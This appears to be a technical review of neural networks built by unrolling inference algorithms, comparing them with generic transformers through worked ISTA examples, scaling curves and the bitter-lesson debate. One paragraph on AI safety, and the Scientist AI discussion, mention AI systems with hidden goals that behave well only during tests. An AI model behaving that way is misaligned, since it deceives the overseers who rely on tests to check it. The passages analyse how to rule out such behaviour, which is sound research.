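# What networks built around a known inference algorithm give up compared with generic transformers

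## Building an inference algorithm into a neural network

In statistics and machine learning, inference means working back from observations to their hidden causes. For example, MRI software reconstructs a patient's anatomy from radio signals, and a decoder recovers a transmitted message from noisy bits. Engineers have algorithms for many such tasks, and since 2010 they have also built neural networks around those algorithms, with each layer corresponding to one step. Most large networks are not designed this way. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the layers are general-purpose, and training alone determines what they compute.

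A network with a built-in algorithm is easier to understand and check because engineers can say in advance what each part is for. But the algorithm also limits the solutions that training can find. As a result, the network may be less accurate than a generic one, handle a narrower range of tasks, or improve less with the same added compute or data.

### Running an algorithm or training a network

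Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, use rain and wet grass to illustrate why inference is hard. Someone with a model of the weather may know how probable wet grass is when it rains. But calculating the probability of rain given wet grass requires summing over every other way the grass could have become wet, such as sleet or a sprinkler, and every combination of these causes. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible causes, so exact answers are usually infeasible to compute.

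For physical measurements, Hauptmann and Öktem (2025), in *Learned iterative networks*, write the data y as A(x) plus an error, where x is the hidden signal and A is the forward operator, a model of how the instrument turns a signal into data. Inference means inverting A to recover x from y. This problem is often ill-posed, meaning that several signals fit the same data or that a slight change in the data greatly changes the answer.

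One way to recover a signal in an inverse problem is to run an algorithm that starts from a guess, computes the data that the guess would have produced, compares them with the real data, corrects the guess and repeats. Another is to train a network on many pairs of data and signals until it outputs the signal directly. The algorithm needs no examples but must start again for every observation, while the network takes a long time to train and then answers fast. Direct training is a particular problem when the inverse is ill-posed, because a network that approximates an unstable inverse must itself react strongly to small changes in its input. *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2025) calls such a network's behaviour on new data doubtful for that reason.

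### ISTA and its learned version

Algorithm unrolling combines the two approaches: it turns a fixed number of steps of an iterative algorithm into the layers of a network and learns some of the quantities in each step from data. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, introduced it for a task from image processing. Sparse coding describes an observation y, say a small patch of a photograph, as a mixture of a few patterns from a fixed dictionary A. The hidden cause is the code x, a list of strengths, one per pattern, most of them zero. The best code minimises

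½ ‖y − Ax‖² + penalty × ‖x‖₁

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x. A larger penalty pushes more entries to zero.

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) finds this minimum by repeating two operations. It moves x a little in the direction that reduces the reconstruction error. Then it shrinks every entry towards zero by a fixed amount, the threshold, and sets any entry smaller than the threshold to exactly zero. With a single pattern a and single numbers for x and y, the update is

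x(k+1) = soft-threshold( x(k) + step × a × (y − a × x(k)) )

and the threshold equals the penalty times the step.

Suppose a = 1, y = 1, the penalty is 0.2 and the step is 0.5, which makes the threshold 0.1. Starting from x = 0, the correction gives 0.5 and shrinkage reduces it to 0.4. The second round gives 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7, which shrinks to 0.6. The next two rounds end at 0.7 and 0.75, and each round halves the remaining distance to the minimum at 0.8. In a network, each round becomes a layer and training chooses the step. With a step of 1, the threshold is 0.2 and the first layer goes from 0 to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, the minimum that a step of 0.5 never reaches in a finite number of rounds.

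With one number nobody needs training to find that step. A real dictionary has hundreds of overlapping patterns, and no single step suits them all. Written for vectors, the ISTA update is

x(k+1) = soft-threshold( B y + S x(k) )

with B = step × Aᵀ and S = I − step × AᵀA, both computed from the dictionary. Gregor and LeCun kept the formula, cut it off after a few rounds, and trained B, S and the thresholds instead of computing them. They called the result LISTA, for learned ISTA. The training examples were image patches paired with their optimal codes, which a slower algorithm had worked out beforehand. Every layer uses the same B, S and thresholds, a practice known as weight tying.

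On patches of 10 × 10 pixels with a dictionary of 100 patterns, one iteration of LISTA produced a code with a squared error of 1.50 relative to the optimal code. One iteration of FISTA, an accelerated form of ISTA, had an error of 21, and FISTA needed 18 iterations to match LISTA's single iteration; with 400 patterns it needed 35. After seven iterations, LISTA's error fell to 0.52. Gregor and LeCun also trained a plain one-layer encoder with the same shrinkage but without the matrix S, and its error was 3.29. S lets the entries of the code compete. When two similar patterns could both account for an edge, S allows one to suppress the other, whereas the plain encoder switches on both.

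Moreau and Bruna (2016) explain why a few trained steps beat an algorithm with an optimality proof. ISTA and FISTA are optimal for a whole class of convex problems, so they make no use of the structure of the particular problem or the distribution of its inputs. LISTA only has to work on inputs like those it was trained on.

In the one-number example, the learned step fails if the pattern changes from a = 1 to a = 1.5 while y stays at 1. ISTA with its step of 0.5 settles within a few rounds near the correct answer, 0.58. The layer with the learned step of 1 outputs 1.3, and adding layers does not help because the output then alternates between 0 and 1.3. Convergence requires a step below 2/a², here about 0.89, and training on a = 1 did not enforce that limit. *Starter-Iterator Neural Operator* (2026) notes that learned parameters need not satisfy the original algorithm's stability or convergence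 conditions unless designers impose constraints. It adds that unrolled networks, like other trained models, can lose accuracy under distribution shift, when the test data differ from the training data. Gregor and LeCun offered no guarantee for LISTA beyond its trained depth, though later theory established convergence guarantees for some versions.

### Message passing and the transformer layer

Other inference algorithms work on a graph, with one node for each unknown quantity and an edge wherever two quantities constrain each other directly. Message passing is computation in which each node updates its state only from what its neighbours send. One round looks like this:

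new state of i = update( old state of i, sum of the messages from i's neighbours )

After k rounds of message passing, a node's state reflects everything within k edges. Belief propagation computes marginal probabilities exactly on trees and approximately on graphs with loops, using messages and an update derived from probability theory. A graph neural network computes both with small trained networks, so the designer specifies only the graph. LISTA fits the same scheme, since each entry of S is the weight on the message from one code entry to another. When Gregor and LeCun deleted about 80% of those connections, the error after one iteration rose only from about 1.6 to about 2.0.

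A transformer layer also passes messages, but between all pairs of nodes. Each node is a token, which may represent a piece of a word, an image patch or a received bit, and carries a vector. The layer multiplies each vector by three trained matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. For tokens i and j, it takes the inner product of i's query with j's key, and a function called softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to one over all j. The layer then averages the values using these weights and adds the result to token i's vector. It runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small network, the same for every token, then transforms each vector separately.

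A generic transformer here means one whose layers were not derived from an algorithm for the task and whose attention does not follow the task's structure. Training determines which tokens exchange information, what they exchange, and how the receiving tokens use it, and the pattern of exchange can change with every input. Each layer normally has its own matrices, so a layer need not continue the computation of the one before it, and nothing makes the stack converge on a solution. Language models do block attention to later words, but that restriction follows the order of the text, not the structure of the problem the text poses. The drawback of this freedom is that n tokens make n² pairs, and the network has to learn from data which pairs matter, whereas with a graph they would be specified from the start.

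### How much a designer can fix

Between ISTA and the generic transformer lies a range of designs, which differ in their degree of constraint.

| Degree of constraint | Fixed in advance | Left to training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole update rule | The formula for every step | The numbers in the formula | LISTA |
| Loop around learned modules | The sequence of operations and the comparison with the data | The networks inside the loop | Variational network for MRI |
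| Connections only | Which nodes exchange information | Messages and updates | Decoder in which a bit attends only to bits that share a parity check with it |
| Repetition only | The use of one block at every step | Everything inside the block | Looped transformer |
| Nothing | No part of an algorithm | The whole computation | Generic transformer |

The loop around learned modules is the common design in medical imaging. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction*, give the update of the variational network, an early example, as

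x(t+1) = x(t) − step × Aᵀ(A x(t) − y) + CNN(x(t))

The middle term is the same correction as in ISTA. In imaging it is called data consistency, because it pulls the current image back into agreement with the scanner's measurements. The last term is a convolutional neural network, a standard network for images, which replaces ISTA's shrinkage step. The correction and the network's learned refinement together make up one step, called a cascade. In the original version, the convolutional network was shallow and based on a hand-designed model of images. Later versions used a U-Net, a much larger general-purpose image network, and performed better. Heckel and colleagues also describe AUTOMAP, which doesn't include A and learns even the physics of the scanner from examples.

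Networks called "unrolled" differ widely in how much of the algorithm they keep. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that some or all of the components of an update can be learned, which also lets the network compensate for errors in the forward operator, the model of the instrument. But the trained network may then no longer solve the problem from which it was derived, so a good result is little evidence about the algorithm until someone checks how much of it remains in the trained network.

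### Reasons to accept a constraint

A constraint supplies information that a generic network has to learn from examples, which can be scarce. In low-dose CT, as Hauptmann and Öktem explain, a real training pair would require scanning the same object at high and low dose and carefully aligning the two images, so researchers mostly train on simulated data. They also argue that general-purpose architectures, including transformers, quickly become infeasible to set up and train for problems of this size, though this limit may ease as budgets grow.

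Engineers also know how the classical algorithms fail. Too large a step makes ISTA oscillate, and too high a penalty wipes out faint features. Anyone can test a reconstruction by applying A to it and comparing the result with the measurements. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) bases its approach to network design on this sort of legibility. It derives each layer as an optimisation step on a stated objective and calls the result a "white box", in contrast to conventional networks designed by trial and error. The description fits the derivation, but it fits the trained network only if the learned matrices keep the roles that the derivation gave them.

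AI safety is another reason to build in a known inference algorithm. A network could pursue goals that its developers never intended, and good behaviour in tests does not rule this out, since a system with hidden goals might behave well only during tests. If someone could show that a network runs a known inference algorithm step for step, and that the algorithm accounts for everything the network computes, that would be some evidence that the network has no goals of its own, because little computation would be left over for planning. This evidence is strongest when the whole update rule is fixed, and much weaker for a loop around a U-Net, which is as opaque as any other network of its size. It also does not rule out misuse, because people could still use an inference algorithm to compute which action would best bring about some harm.

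*Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference* (Karan, Shah and colleagues, 2024) unrolls approximate message passing (AMP) into a network with trainable denoising functions. AMP is a relative of ISTA that adds a momentum term and replaces the shrinkage at each step with a denoising function. The paper proves that gradient descent approximately recovers the denoising functions of Bayes AMP, the version that uses the true statistics of the signal. The theorem assumes random Gaussian measurements, independent signal entries from one smooth distribution, and a signal whose length tends to infinity. In experiments outside those conditions, networks with additional trained parameters were more accurate than Bayes AMP, but it remains unclear which algorithm those networks run.

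Scientist AI, the best-known proposal for an AI system without goals, uses an ordinary neural network for inference rather than one built around a known algorithm. In this proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a world model generates causal theories to explain data and weighs them by probability, and an inference machine answers questions using those theories. They considered Markov chain Monte Carlo, a classical family of sampling algorithms, for the inference machine but rejected it because it can be very slow and inaccurate. They also expect that many of the network's quick answers will be hard to interpret. Their case against hidden goals rests on the training set-up, in which the objective has a single correct answer to every consistent question, the network keeps no memory between queries, and the questions concern an imagined world that its answers cannot influence. They add that a hidden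 agenda would use up computation the network needs for its predictions, and they call for more research on this point. They do not base their case on the use of a known algorithm. Doing so would help where the case is weakest, because a real network only approximates the single correct answer and its internal workings remain unknown.

### What a fair comparison has to match

An accuracy gap between a constrained network and a generic one means little unless the two had similar resources. Parameters are the easiest resource to count and can mislead on their own, because a network with ten tied layers has the parameters of one layer but takes as much compute to run as ten. Training compute and training data also have to match, or at least be reported with the result. Tuning effort is the hardest to measure. Research groups tend to spend more time tuning their own design than the baseline, and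 few report how much. Heckel and colleagues caution that rankings of MRI methods depend on the problem set-up and the metrics, so one benchmark is seldom enough to show which network is better.

LISTA's advantage over FISTA shrinks a little when measured in multiplications instead of iterations. With 100 pixels and 400 patterns, one LISTA iteration takes about 200,000 multiplications if the implementation doesn't exploit the zeros in the code, and one FISTA iteration takes about 80,000. FISTA needs 35 iterations to match one LISTA iteration, which amounts to 14 times the work. This count excludes the computation needed to train LISTA and to produce the optimal codes it learns from. A comparison at a single budget also shows only the size of the gap at that budget. Determining whether the gap widens or closes with scale requires measuring both networks at several budgets.

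Two measures need a definition. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the accuracy of an image in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀( peak value² / mean squared error )

For pixel values between 0 and 1, a mean squared error of 0.001 gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB. The scale is logarithmic, so an increase of 3 dB means half the squared error, while an increase of 0.1 dB, which may separate two neighbours in a results table, means about 2% less. Frame error rate is the share of transmitted codewords that a decoder gets wrong in at least one bit. It is stricter than counting wrong bits. If each bit of a 100-bit codeword independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the frame error rate is about 9.5%. It also depends heavily on channel noise, so two decoders are comparable only at the same noise level.

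## The bitter lesson and what it predicts for constrained networks

AI researchers commonly expect constrained networks to lose to generic ones once compute budgets are large enough. The best-known source of this view is Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that over 70 years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation" had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge, and by a large margin. Sutton attributed this to the falling price of computation. During a single research project the available compute hardly changes, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system. Over a slightly longer period far more compute becomes available, and the methods that can use it win.

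### Sutton's evidence

The essay's examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed 20 years later, when programs combined search with a value function, learned from self-play, that estimates how good a position is. In speech recognition, statistical methods based on hidden Markov models beat systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract in the 1970s. Deep learning later took over with even less built-in knowledge. In computer vision, deep networks replaced hand-designed edge detectors and feature descriptors.

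In each case, Sutton saw built-in knowledge help in the short term and progress then plateau, until a breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning, the two methods that seem to him to scale without limit. He concluded that researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find structure. He listed simple ways of thinking about space, objects and symmetries among the things to leave out.

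Sutton thought that encoding knowledge and scaling computation need not conflict, but that in practice they usually do. Time spent encoding knowledge leaves researchers less time to work on scaling, and the encoded knowledge tends to complicate a method until it no longer suits large-scale computation.

In all four examples, people had only rough ideas of how a solution should work. No one could write down what makes a Go position good, for instance. But engineers who reconstruct MRI scans know the physics of the scanner, and the designer of an error-correcting code knows its rules exactly. The essay includes no case in which the built-in knowledge was exact, so its history is weaker evidence about MRI reconstruction and decoding.

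### An algorithm as knowledge or as method

An inference algorithm usually combines a general method with knowledge about a particular problem. In ISTA, the general method is the correction loop, which works for many problems and, like search, gives better answers the longer it runs. The knowledge is in the dictionary and the sparsity penalty, which express what someone believes about images. Extra rounds bring the code closer to the minimum of the objective, but that minimum may differ from the truth. In the one-number example, ISTA would converge to 0.8 even if the true strength were 1, because the penalty pulls every answer towards zero, and more compute can't correct that error.

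Several of the winning systems in Sutton's essay also ran algorithms that people had written. A Go program that searches with a learned value function is arranged much like an MRI network with a loop around learned modules. A speech recogniser based on a hidden Markov model infers its hidden states by belief propagation along a chain. The essay first presents this design as the general method that beat systems built on knowledge of phonetics, and then as a method that deep learning surpassed.

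*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) goes further and argues that most advances came from inventing structures that could use more compute, not from the compute itself. Basic recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, do far worse than transformers at language modelling even with substantially more compute and data. On this view, the transformer is also a human design, and it differs from an unrolled optimiser in how much it assumes about the task.

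Unrolling an iterative algorithm loses some of its generality, because an unrolled network can't run more rounds on a hard input, as ISTA can. Additional compute has to go into larger learned modules, more layers or longer training. There is little room for larger modules if the whole update rule is fixed, but a loop around a U-Net can use a larger U-Net.

Sutton's argument is therefore strongest against a network whose fixed part is wrong or incomplete and whose learned part is too small to compensate. It is weaker against a correct model of an instrument. It hardly applies to weight tying, which builds in no assumptions about images or molecules, although tying can have other drawbacks.

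### Error curves and crossovers

To test the prediction, it helps to write the error as a function of training compute C:

error(C) = floor + coefficient × C^(−exponent)

The floor is the error that remains however much compute is used. The coefficient sets the height of the rest of the curve, and the exponent sets how fast it falls. Without a floor, the curve is a straight line on a log-log plot, so researchers often call the exponent the slope and a difference in coefficient an offset. In these terms, Sutton claims that built-in knowledge lowers the coefficient but raises the floor or reduces the exponent.

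Here is an invented example, with C in arbitrary units:

- constrained network: 0.04 + 0.10 × C^(−0.25)
- generic network: 0.40 × C^(−0.25)

The curves cross at a C of about 3,160, where 0.30 × C^(−0.25) equals 0.04. The table below gives both curves, plus one for a constrained network without a floor and one for a generic network with a floor.

| C | Constrained, floor 0.04 | Generic, no floor | Constrained, no floor | Generic, floor 0.04 |
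|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.140 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.440 |
| 256 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.140 |
| 3,160 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.080 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.041 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.044 |

A research group that stopped at C = 256 would find the constrained network's error 35% lower and might recommend it, but that advantage would disappear with about 12 times the compute.

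If the constraint is instead correct and adds no error floor, the generic network's error is four times as high at every budget, so the curves never cross. The generic network always needs 4⁴ = 256 times as much compute to match the constrained one.

A floor can also come from the data, for example from measurement noise that no network can remove. Both networks then have the same floor, and the gap between them is 0.30 × C^(−0.25), which falls from 0.30 at C = 1 to 0.03 at C = 10,000 and continues towards zero. The generic network never overtakes the constrained one and still needs 256 times the compute to match it, even though the curves on a chart seem about to cross. A narrowing gap is therefore weak evidence for the bitter lesson unless someone has estimated the noise floor and subtracted it.

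The exponents may differ too. If the constrained network had no floor but an exponent of 0.20 instead of 0.25, the generic one would overtake it at a C of about 10¹², far beyond the budgets in the table. In real data, a floor and a small exponent are hard to tell apart. The local slope of the first constrained curve falls from 0.18 at C = 1 to 0.06 at the crossover, but a study covering only a factor of ten in compute could fit a straight line through any part of the curve. Distinguishing a floor from a small exponent takes measurements over several powers of ten in compute.

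### Replies to the essay

These curves assume that training data never run out. The newsletter Import AI (2019) reported a response from Max Welling of the University of Amsterdam, who argued that data may be as important as compute. He called the bias-variance tradeoff the most fundamental lesson of machine learning. A model with few assumptions can fit almost anything, including the noise in a small training set. Strong assumptions reduce the number of examples a model needs, but it makes errors where those assumptions are false. When examples are scarce, as in low-dose CT, a generic network may run out of data long before it reaches the crossover.

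The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed to convolutional networks, which people designed to respond to an object the same way wherever it appears in the frame. He estimated that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. In his essay, Sutton accepts convolution and "certain kinds of invariances" as part of modern vision systems, which is in some tension with his advice to leave symmetries out.

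Brooks also argued that learning only moves the human effort elsewhere. People still design an architecture for each problem, choose a training regime and label huge datasets, and he wanted comparisons to count all the human work, data and compute a solution requires. That is a fair demand, but a constraint can save a great deal of compute and still limit the accuracy a network can reach, however much compute it is given. His warning that slower progress in chips and rising power use would make Sutton's approach impractical has held up less well, at least for the richest companies. By 2024 the largest language models took about 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs) to train.

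Many people have cited the essay in support of scaling up language models, but Sutton is less sure that these models are an example of the bitter lesson. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he agreed that they use massive computation, but added that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", through the text they learn from. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. He also described the lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70.

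If training text counts as human knowledge, a generic network can learn a lot of it without any constraint on its architecture. This matters less for tasks where a simulator can produce the examples. A program can generate almost any number of colliding objects or noisy codewords, so a generic network trained on them need not depend on what people have written.

### Language model architectures

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested whether architecture changes the slope. They trained more than 100 language models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They measured how well each model predicted text and, after further training, how well it did on language-understanding tasks. Then they fitted straight lines of performance against compute. The table shows the slopes for five of the architectures. A higher slope means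 a larger gain from added compute, but these slopes are not the exponents in the formula above.

| Design | What changes | Slope, text prediction | Slope, later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Nothing | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer | Repeats the same layers with tied weights | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Evolved Transformer | Layer design found by automated search | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Performer | Cheaper approximation of attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
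| ALBERT | One set of weights for all layers | 0.08 | −0.12 |

The standard transformer improved fastest with compute on both measures, though it was not the best model at every size. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the Evolved Transformer beat it at the second-smallest size (66.2 to 65.3) but trailed it at the largest (78.3 to 81.5).

With tied weights, the base-size Universal Transformer used nearly twice the compute of the base transformer per forward pass but scored lower on SuperGLUE, 67.9 against 74.0. Tay and colleagues first tried to scale it by adding repetitions, the natural way to give an iterative algorithm more compute. This brought no improvement, so they widened its layers instead. When text prediction was plotted against parameters instead of compute, the Universal Transformer had a steeper slope than the transformer, 0.56 against 0.47. This suggests that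 the tied model was short of parameters, which may matter a lot in language modelling because models have to store many facts.

The evidence has limits. All the models trained for the same number of steps, and the compute figures cover a single forward pass, so Tay and colleagues did not optimize the mix of model size and training length for each compute budget. Tuning also affects the scaling slope, and they warn that they scaled the largest Switch Transformer poorly. Most importantly, none of the ten architectures has an inference algorithm for its task built in, so the study shows that architecture can change the benefit from scale but not how a built-in algorithm would affect it.

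### Symmetry in a physics task

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, tested a constraint from Sutton's own list. A network is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output in the same way. The task was to predict how three to ten rigid objects move as they fall and collide, given their positions at two earlier moments. One network was a standard transformer and the other an equivariant transformer of similar layout, whose channels hold geometric quantities such as directions and rotations. Training budgets ran from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and at each budget the team tried several combinations of model size and training length. The best achievable losses, measured as squared error, followed

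- standard transformer: 1.03 × C^(−0.268)
- equivariant transformer: 0.14 × C^(−0.236)

The 95% confidence intervals of the exponents, 0.213 to 0.284 and 0.212 to 0.267, overlap almost completely. Only the offset clearly differed, with the equivariant network's loss about half the standard transformer's throughout. On the fitted curves at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the standard transformer needs about 12 times the compute to match the equivariant network's loss. The data cannot distinguish the difference in exponents from zero, so the fitted curves' crossing point near 10²⁷ FLOPs is not a reliable estimate.

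Brehmer and colleagues left the floor out of both fits because cross-validation favoured omitting it. This is expected when a constraint is correct. The simulated physics obeys the symmetry exactly, so a network that enforces it rules out no correct solution.

The twelvefold advantage may not hold on real hardware. The FLOP counts are idealised, and models with equal counts differed in training time by up to a factor of ten. The equivariant network was one of the main sources of this discrepancy because its code runs many small operations. Sutton's complaint that built-in knowledge complicates a method applies here, although better software could remove some of the overhead.

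The equivariant network's lead grew with less data, as Welling's argument implies. But when the team used data augmentation, applying random symmetry transformations to the training examples, the standard transformer became just as data-efficient, provided it trained for thousands of passes over the small dataset. The team still had to know the symmetry, but supplied it through the data instead of the architecture.

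The standard transformer in this comparison also had some built-in structure. Half of its attention heads could attend only to parts of the same object, and both networks had to move each object as a rigid whole, which improved accuracy substantially in early trials. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of one symmetry and does not measure the disadvantage of learning everything from scratch.

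### Molecules without a graph

Networks that predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms usually have a built-in graph in which each atom exchanges messages only with atoms within a fixed radius. Many also enforce rotational symmetry. The constant offset seen in the collision task may not hold for these networks. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) compared several architectures that encode symmetry to different degrees and found that the scaling exponents for model size, data and compute depended on the architecture.

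In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) used neither a graph nor built-in symmetry. They gave an unmodified transformer the coordinates and types of the atoms, plus the total charge and spin, and trained it on OMol25, a large set of molecules with energies and forces from quantum-chemical calculations. On molecules with compositions outside the training set, a billion-parameter version reached what they call competitive accuracy against eSEN, a graph network with built-in symmetry, trained on the same data with matched compute.

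They also fitted scaling curves to transformers of 5, 30 and 90 million parameters, trained for one to six passes over four million examples, and correctly predicted the error of a 306-million-parameter model. In a first training stage, performance was still improving at a billion parameters. The main text gives such curves only for the transformer and compares it with eSEN at a single budget. The gap there is small or absent, but a comparison at one budget can't show whether the slopes differ.

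A fixed radius could in principle create a floor, because two groups of atoms separated by more than the radius cannot exchange messages. But in a test with two water molecules, both the transformer and a small eSEN model accurately reproduced how the interaction energy changes with distance.

The trained transformer had learned much of the structure that designers normally impose. In its early layers, attention fell off roughly with the square of the distance between atoms and dropped between 6 and 12 ångströms, about where designers of graph networks set the radius. In later layers, attention reached further, especially for atoms with few close neighbours, which a fixed radius does not allow. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of what a network computes, so Kreiman and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial energies that followed a known power of distance. The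 power they estimated from the attention weights tracked the true one, and came closer to it with more data and larger models.

The transformer recovered this structure, but in a form that is somewhat harder to read. In a graph network the radius is a number in the code, whereas Kreiman and colleagues had to estimate the transformer's radius from its attention weights after training, and their estimates varied by layer and by atom.

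## Sparse recovery and denoising: the cost of keeping an algorithm's guarantees

Many classical algorithms provably converge. A trained version can fail to converge, as LISTA does when its learned step is too long for a new dictionary. Designers can preserve the guarantee by restricting what training may change. This restriction has barely reduced accuracy in sparse recovery, but in image denoising it has lowered performance by between 0.14 and 1.4 dB, depending on how strong a guarantee the designer wants.

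### When LISTA converges

Sparse recovery starts from measurements y = Ax + noise, with fewer measurements than unknowns and a signal x that has few non-zero entries. The aim is to find the true signal, not the minimum of ISTA's objective. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, worked out what LISTA's matrices must look like if its output is to approach the true signal as the number of layers grows. They gave each layer k its own matrices Bₖ and Sₖ and its own threshold θₖ, whereas Gregor and LeCun had used one set for all layers. For noiseless measurements, they proved that convergence on all signals with at most s non-zero entries of bounded size requires

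- Sₖ − (I − BₖA) → 0
- θₖ → 0

Once x(k) equals the true signal x, the next layer has to leave it unchanged. Before shrinkage, the layer computes BₖAx + Sₖx, which equals x for every sparse x only if Sₖ = I − BₖA. Any threshold above zero would then shrink a correct answer. In the one-number example with a = 1 and a true strength of 1, a layer with a step of 1 outputs 1 minus its threshold, so thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 give 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. ISTA stops at 0.8 because its constant penalty keeps the threshold at 0.2.

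Imposing the first condition on every layer gives the coupled network:

x(k+1) = soft-threshold( x(k) + Bₖ (y − A x(k)) )

This is ISTA's update with a trained matrix in place of step × Aᵀ. Chen and colleagues proved that if the signals are sparse enough, there are matrices and thresholds for which

error after k layers ≤ s × b × e^(−ck) + C × noise

Here b is the largest size of an entry, and the constants c and C depend on A and s. The error bound falls by a constant factor per layer until it reaches the noise level. ISTA generally converges only at a rate of 1/k, and FISTA at 1/k².

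The proof picks each row of Bₖ so that it responds with exactly 1 to its own pattern and as weakly as possible to all the others. The largest of these unwanted responses is μ. The proof sets each threshold just high enough to cancel any unwanted response that the remaining error could cause, so entries that should be zero stay at zero. Adding up the errors of the s non-zero entries shows that one layer multiplies the worst-case error by at most μ(2s − 1). With μ = 0.1, this factor is 0.5 for three non-zero entries but 1.1 for six, so with six the bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

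To test the theory, Chen and colleagues trained 16-layer networks on random problems with 250 measurements and 500 unknowns, about 50 of them non-zero. In an ordinary LISTA trained without either condition, Sₖ approached I − BₖA and the thresholds approached zero in the later layers. The coupled network matched ordinary LISTA's final error with a third of the parameters, both with and without noise, and its intermediate layers were more accurate.

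The theorem explains only part of this success. For any A of this size, μ is at least 1/√499, or about 0.045, so the factor μ(2s − 1) stays below 1 only for signals with at most 11 non-zero entries. The test signals had more than four times as many, so the theorem's worst-case guarantee doesn't cover them. Their fast convergence is an experimental finding about typical random signals.

### Two trained numbers per layer

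Liu and colleagues fixed even more of the network in 2019. Their analytic LISTA (ALISTA) computes one matrix W from A before training and uses it in every layer. Ablin, Moreau and colleagues (2019), in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding*, give the rule for computing it:

minimise the sum of the squared entries of WᵀA, with every diagonal entry of WᵀA equal to 1

This is nearly the criterion from the convergence proof, but it uses the sum of squared unwanted responses instead of the largest unwanted response. Training then chooses only a step size and a threshold for each layer. An intermediate variant, TiLISTA, learns a single matrix and lets each layer rescale it. The parameter counts in *Data-Driven Performance Guarantees for Classical and Learned Optimizers* (2024) give the following sizes for a 16-layer network for the problem above.

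| Network | What training chooses | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LISTA | Two matrices and a threshold per layer | 6,000,016 |
| Coupled LISTA | One matrix and a threshold per layer | 2,000,016 |
| TiLISTA | One matrix in total, two numbers per layer | 125,032 |
| ALISTA | Two numbers per layer | 32 |

The analytic matrix works as well as the learned ones, according to *Algorithm Unfolding for Block-sparse and MMV Problems with Reduced Training Overhead* (2022). On these problems, training millions of matrix entries therefore adds almost nothing over computing the matrix from A, but this computation requires knowing A. *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025) points out that the original LISTA left its matrices free because its designers did not assume a known, fixed dictionary.

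ALISTA gives up some flexibility because it applies the same step sizes and thresholds to every signal. Behrens, Sauder and Jung (2020), in *Neurally Augmented ALISTA*, found that these values work well on average but are often suboptimal for an individual signal. They added a small recurrent network that sets the step size and threshold for each signal as the reconstruction proceeds. The resulting algorithm's advantage over existing ones grew as the number of measurements fell relative to the number of unknowns. The added network is opaque, but it controls only those two numbers in each layer.

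ALISTA's performance also depends on the training goal. It failed when Ablin and colleagues trained networks to minimise ISTA's objective instead of recovering a known true signal. They proved that a layer of the coupled form leaves every minimiser of the objective unchanged only if its matrix is a multiple of Aᵀ, which ALISTA's matrix generally is not. Their result implies that the last layers of any network of this form that converges to the minimum are ordinary ISTA steps with learned step sizes. Their own network, SLISTA, learns only one step size per layer and was competitive with the best unrolled networks when the solutions were sparse enough.

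Sparsity matters because ISTA's step has to be safe for every possible code, so it depends on all the patterns in the dictionary. If most entries of the code are zero, only a few patterns matter and a longer step is safe. Ablin and colleagues derived a formula for how much longer the step can be when the dictionary is large and random. With twice as many patterns as measurements, it gives a step 2.8 times as long when 10% of the entries are non-zero, 1.5 times as long when half are, and no gain when all are. In a small 20-layer example, the learned steps became longer where the safe step did.

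Photographs are only approximately sparse, so the theorems do not strictly apply to them. Chen and colleagues tested a coupled network on photographs anyway, using a version that also exempted the largest entries from shrinkage. It reconstructed patches of 256 pixels from 20% to 60% as many measurements as pixels. It scored 28.25 dB at 20% and 36.39 dB at 60%, compared with 28.17 and 35.99 dB for ordinary LISTA. ReconNet, a 2016 network without a built-in solver, scored 27.18 and 32.44 dB. Because ReconNet is a weak stand-in for today's generic networks, these results are better evidence about the two versions of LISTA than about the value of building in an algorithm.

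### Learned regularisers for images

For images, the ℓ₁ penalty is too crude a description of what makes a signal plausible. Researchers therefore replace it with a learned regulariser R, a function that is small for plausible images, and reconstruct by minimising

½ ‖Ax − y‖² + α × R(x)

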